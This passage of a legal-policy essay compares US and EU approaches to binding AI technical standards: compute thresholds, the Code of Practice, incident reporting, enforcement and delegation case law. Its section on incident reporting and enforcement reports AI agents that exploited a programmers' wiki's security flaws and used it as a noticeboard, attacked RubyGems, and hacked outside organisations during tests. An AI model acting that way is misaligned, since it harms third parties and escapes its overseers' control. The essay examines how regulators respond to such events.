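The law lets developers raise most of the excluded reasons in other ways. A developer that thinks 60 is too low can comment on the proposed rule, sue to have it set aside, or petition the agency to change it. If the rule allows waivers, *WAIT Radio v. FCC* (1969) requires the agency to consider serious applications carefully. Officials may also decide not to prosecute, and courts rarely review that choice. A developer with a good reason for release can therefore try to persuade someone with the power to permit or excuse it, but has no right to release without permission.

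The FRONTIER Act would also limit what judges can weigh. Before ordering someone to stop an activity, a court normally asks whether the party seeking the order would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. If a developer broke an emergency order, the court would have to order it to comply without considering this. A developer that wanted to release a suspended model during an epidemic could apply to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have 14 days to answer. If it released the model on the third day, it would risk a penalty of $10 million a day. Anyone who broke the order willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

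## How does European Union law make technical standards bind?

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, states duties in general terms and leaves the tests, formats and numbers to other documents. Public officials write some of these documents and private bodies write others. None binds quite as Rule T would, because each leaves a developer some way not to follow it.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Who can block or replace it | What a developer that departs from it must do |
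|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | The legislature, then the Commission | Parliament or the Council | Persuade the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk |
| Code of Practice | Independent experts | The Commission, if it finds the Code inadequate | Show that it meets its duties by other means |
| Harmonised standard | Private standards bodies | The Commission, by refusing to publish the reference | Prove compliance without a presumption in its favour |
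| Common specification | The Commission | A committee of member states | Justify a solution that is at least equivalent |

### The compute threshold

The heaviest duties on general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", roughly a risk of harm on the scale of the whole European market or society. The text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page presumes a model is capable enough to pose such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This is a tenth of the figure in the American state laws, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations falls under the European duties but not California's. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training a model of this size costs tens of millions of euros.

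The Commission can change the number by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, where national ministers sit, objects within a few months. The FRONTIER Act would let its agency only raise the American figure, but the Commission can raise or lower the European one. It can also add benchmarks, so a test score like Rule T's might one day help determine which developers have these duties.

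A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. The developer may argue at the same time that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 52*). The Commission's guidelines require this argument to be about the model's capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025), so a good filter would probably not be enough. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply.

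The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance because many businesses use it. The developer can ask for a reassessment only after six months, and only if it has new reasons.

### The Code of Practice

Developers of these models must evaluate them, protect them against theft, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't specify which tests to run or what results are acceptable. Independent experts filled in much of this detail in a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. About 1,000 people and organisations helped draft it.

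A company that signs the Code's safety chapter promises to define risk levels by what its models can do, to decide which levels are acceptable, and not to release a model whose risk is unacceptable. As in California, each developer therefore chooses its own threshold. The main difference is that the developer must send its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties. Officials can then question a lax threshold before anything goes wrong.

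According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign.

Signing a code helps a company show that it complies but is not conclusive proof. The Commission once had the power to approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed this power in July 2026. Its preamble states that the codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity.

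In practice the Code may bind more tightly than that. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects companies to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". The Act itself only requires Meta to meet the Act's duties by adequate means. If officials used the Code's chapters as a checklist for everyone, Meta would be following a rule that it had refused and that no legislature had passed. An American court might set aside guidance that an agency used this way, as one did in *Appalachian Power*.

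The Commission can also create something like Rule T more directly. If the AI Office finds the Code inadequate, Article 56 of the Act lets the Commission write common rules for these duties itself.

### What counts as a serious incident?

The Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but sets no number of days. The Code requires its signatories to submit a first report within two days of learning that a model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. In November 2025 the Commission published a standard template for reports, according to Bénin Web TV's *OpenAI : l'UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné*. The template and the deadlines together come close to Rule F.

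Events in 2026 showed that the EU rules, like the American laws, define when a company must report an incident much more vaguely than the form the report must take. Between May and July, thousands of agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German site for programmers, as a noticeboard. Researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, some of which tried to exploit the site's security flaws, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report. But the Code's deadlines do not cover this kind of event, according to Constantin's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026).

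OpenAI filed no formal report about another incident, in which its agents had attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be to require a report. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) reports that OpenAI has said the industry lacks a clear standard for reporting misalignment, or unintended behaviour by AI. Even if companies all use the same form, their reports won't be comparable if only some of them count misuse of a wiki as an incident.

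### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, lists its powers. It can demand information, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is therefore €600 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The Commission can also accept a company's promises and make them legally binding, which nobody can do with the promises in the White House accord.

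The AI Office was due to gain 38 more staff as enforcement began, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office, as Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports, and can alert the Commission to a model the panel considers dangerous.

According to Mätzler, the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of released models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not been in informal contact with the office.

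In October, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had also received requests, after their models hacked outside organisations during tests that summer. According to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office had found the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

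A formal case would test how far the Act reaches. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that legal experts have questioned whether the Act applies, because both incidents happened during tests. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption makes most sense for experiments that affect nobody outside the company, but its wording does not make clear what happens when an experiment does affect outsiders. Much may depend on whether the models involved were already on the market.

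### Standards for high-risk systems

The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that scores loan applicants or an AI safety component in a medical device. These systems must be suitably accurate and secure, use good data and allow human oversight. The Act leaves the details to harmonised standards, following a method that the European Ombudsman traces to 1985. Under this "New Approach", legislation contains only essential requirements, and standards bodies work out the technical means of meeting them.

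The Commission first sends a formal request to the European standards organisations. For AI, a joint committee of two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standards, and national standards bodies comment and vote on them. The Commission then checks each standard against its request and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*. The law then presumes that a provider that follows the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40* shows that this presumption can also apply to general-purpose models, so a standards body could in principle write a version of Rule T.

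If the standards bodies refuse a request, miss a deadline or deliver unsuitable standards, the Commission may write common specifications instead. These also carry a presumption of conformity. One ground for writing them is that the relevant standards do not deal adequately with fundamental rights.

The standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline. The first draft, on quality management, reached public consultation on 30 October 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Standardisation of the AI Act*. The Commission could have turned to common specifications, but it proposed delaying the high-risk rules instead. Its original plan tied the start of those rules to the availability of standards and similar documents, with a final date after which the rules would apply regardless, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. Delays in standards work could therefore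 have postponed duties that Parliament had already approved. The final text sets fixed dates instead. Rules for systems such as credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than first scheduled, and rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than first scheduled.

### Voluntary, but expensive to refuse

Providers do not have to follow harmonised standards, but a provider that uses its own method must prove that the method satisfies the Act, and may have to pay a third party to check. Some European product laws let a manufacturer certify its own product if it has followed the relevant harmonised standards. Under the Omnibus amendments, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can still do this only if it also follows harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems.

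Suppose that following the standards would cost a manufacturer €300,000. Its own method is just as safe and costs €200,000, but using it requires an outside assessor, who charges €80,000. A 10% chance that the assessor rejects the method and causes a €500,000 delay adds another €50,000 on average. This brings the expected cost of the manufacturer's own method to €330,000, so it follows the standards instead. A small company that could not survive the delay has even less choice.

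This pressure differs from exclusionary authority, under which a rule replaces some of a developer's own reasons. Suppose Rule T were a harmonised standard and a developer's model scored 63. The developer could release the model without the filter if it had good evidence that it had met the Act's general duty to reduce systemic risk. That evidence could include the months of study that Rule T would otherwise have excluded, and proof that the one drug company it wanted to supply kept the model on isolated computers. But the developer could not cite lost revenue to justify leaving a serious risk in place, because the general duty is compulsory and leaves the developer to choose only the means of reducing the risk.

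If the Commission rejects the developer's evidence and orders a withdrawal, the developer has to obey unless a court suspends or annuls the decision. A harmonised standard therefore lets a developer act on its own judgement first, at its own risk. Exclusion from the market comes later, through an official decision about one model.

This arrangement suits a regulator that knows less than the companies, because it rewards them for producing evidence. It is much less suited to preventing catastrophes. When several developers each act on their own judgement, one mistaken release is enough to cause a catastrophe, and an investigation afterwards may come too late. Where a standard guards against biological weapons, a developer that wants to depart from it should need approval before release.

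### What the Court of Justice allows

EU law also limits delegation. In *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), an Italian steel company challenged a bill for its share of the cost of imported scrap metal. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let private bodies run the scheme. The Court of Justice annulled the demand for payment, holding that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers under its supervision, but not discretion wide enough to let the recipient make policy.

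The court applied this more generously in *United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014). A regulation allowed the European Securities and Markets Authority, a public agency, to ban short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price) in an emergency. The United Kingdom argued that the agency had too much discretion, but the court upheld the power because the regulation set detailed conditions for using it and judges could review each decision. The EU could therefore probably create an agency with power to suspend dangerous AI models on similar terms. It has not yet needed one, because the AI Office is part of the Commission.

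These cases are harder to apply to standards bodies. *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016) arose from a youth centre in Dublin whose floors cracked because the crushed stone under them contained pyrite. An Irish court asked the Court of Justice to interpret the harmonised standard for such stone. The court agreed to do so because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, even though a private body writes it and compliance is voluntary. It stressed that the Commission initiates and monitors the drafting, and that a standard has legal effects only after the Commission publishes a reference to it.

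Both sides of the argument over delegation can use the judgment. If harmonised standards are part of EU law, it is harder to describe them as mere technical advice, and *Meroni* becomes more relevant. But the Commission controls the process, as *Meroni* requires. Whether the delegation is allowed may depend on how much policy a standard contains. When a standards body specifies how to run Rule T's test, it is doing the sort of work that the court allows institutions to delegate. If it also chooses the figure of 60, it is deciding how much danger the public should accept, and the Commission would need to make that decision its own.

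Even the Commission might not be allowed to choose the number without guidance, because the EU treaties reserve the "essential elements" of a policy to the legislature. In *Parliament v Council* (2012), the court annulled rules giving border guards powers to stop and search ships, because these powers involved political choices and affected fundamental rights. EU law is probably stricter here than American law, under which Congress could tell an agency to protect the public with an adequate margin of safety.

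In *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (2024), two non-profit groups had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three of them on toys. The Commission refused, mainly because the standards bodies sell them and own the copyright. The court annulled the refusal, ruling that the public interest in reading the law outweighed these reasons. In the United States, anyone can read an incorporated standard free of charge at the Office of the Federal Register, though people must often pay for their own copy. In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), a federal appeals court held that copyright law allowed one of the two groups to post incorporated standards online. Under a harmonised version of Rule T, the test questions could probably stay secret, but not the limit of 60.

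### Who should settle questions of rights?

Critics of this system accept that engineers can write a good standard for crushed stone, but they object that the AI Act asks the same kind of body to decide questions about fundamental rights. In 2021 the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that much of the real rule-making under the Act would happen in standards committees. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, reported that more than half the members of the AI standards committee came from companies or consultancies. Consumer groups and trade unions can take part in the work but cannot vote on the result.

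In credit scoring, a technical choice can settle a question of rights. Suppose 80 of every 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan, and 60 of every 100 in another. Software that predicted perfectly would make no errors, but it would approve 80% of the first group and 60% of the second. If a standard required a 70% approval rate for both groups, the lender would have to refuse ten of every 100 applicants in the first group who would have repaid, and lend to ten of every 100 in the second who would not. The first result would meet a standard that measured only errors, and the second would meet one that measured only approval rates. Statisticians can explain this conflict, but they cannot use statistics to decide which outcome is fairer.

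Defenders reply that officials lack the expertise to write detailed standards, and that the Commission keeps control. It sets the subjects and the deadline in its request, pays for some of the work, and has consultants check drafts. A member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a finished standard. Since a 2022 reform, only national standards bodies, not companies, can cast the key votes on standards that the Commission requests. This makes it harder for one large company to dominate, although companies still supply many of the experts who write the drafts and advise the national bodies.

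The Commission can keep standards within the scope of its request, but it has less control over the value judgements in them. If it requests only methods to detect and reduce bias, a standard based on either measure of fairness might satisfy the request. The Commission can refuse to publish a standard but cannot rewrite it. An American court thought a similar power over horseracing rules inadequate. The Commission is in a better position because it can write its own common specification when a standard fails to protect rights. But if it would rather delay the law than use this power, as it did when the 2025 deadline passed, the standards bodies have little reason to fear being replaced.

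Defenders also argue that standards impose nothing, since a provider can comply in another way. This is a fair reply to a company that dislikes a standard and can afford an assessor, but not to the loan applicants, who cannot opt out of whichever measure of fairness the lender adopts. The applicants elect the European Parliament and the governments that sit in the Council, but they have no say in the national bodies that voted for that measure.

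Standards bodies have a strong claim to write formats and test methods, where their expertise matters most and a poor choice usually causes inconvenience rather than injustice. For credit scoring, they could specify how to calculate both error rates and approval rates. The Commission could choose between these measures when it requests the standard, and publish its reasons before the committee starts work. It would not need a new law to do this, but the legislature would have to make the choice if it amounted to an essential element of the policy.
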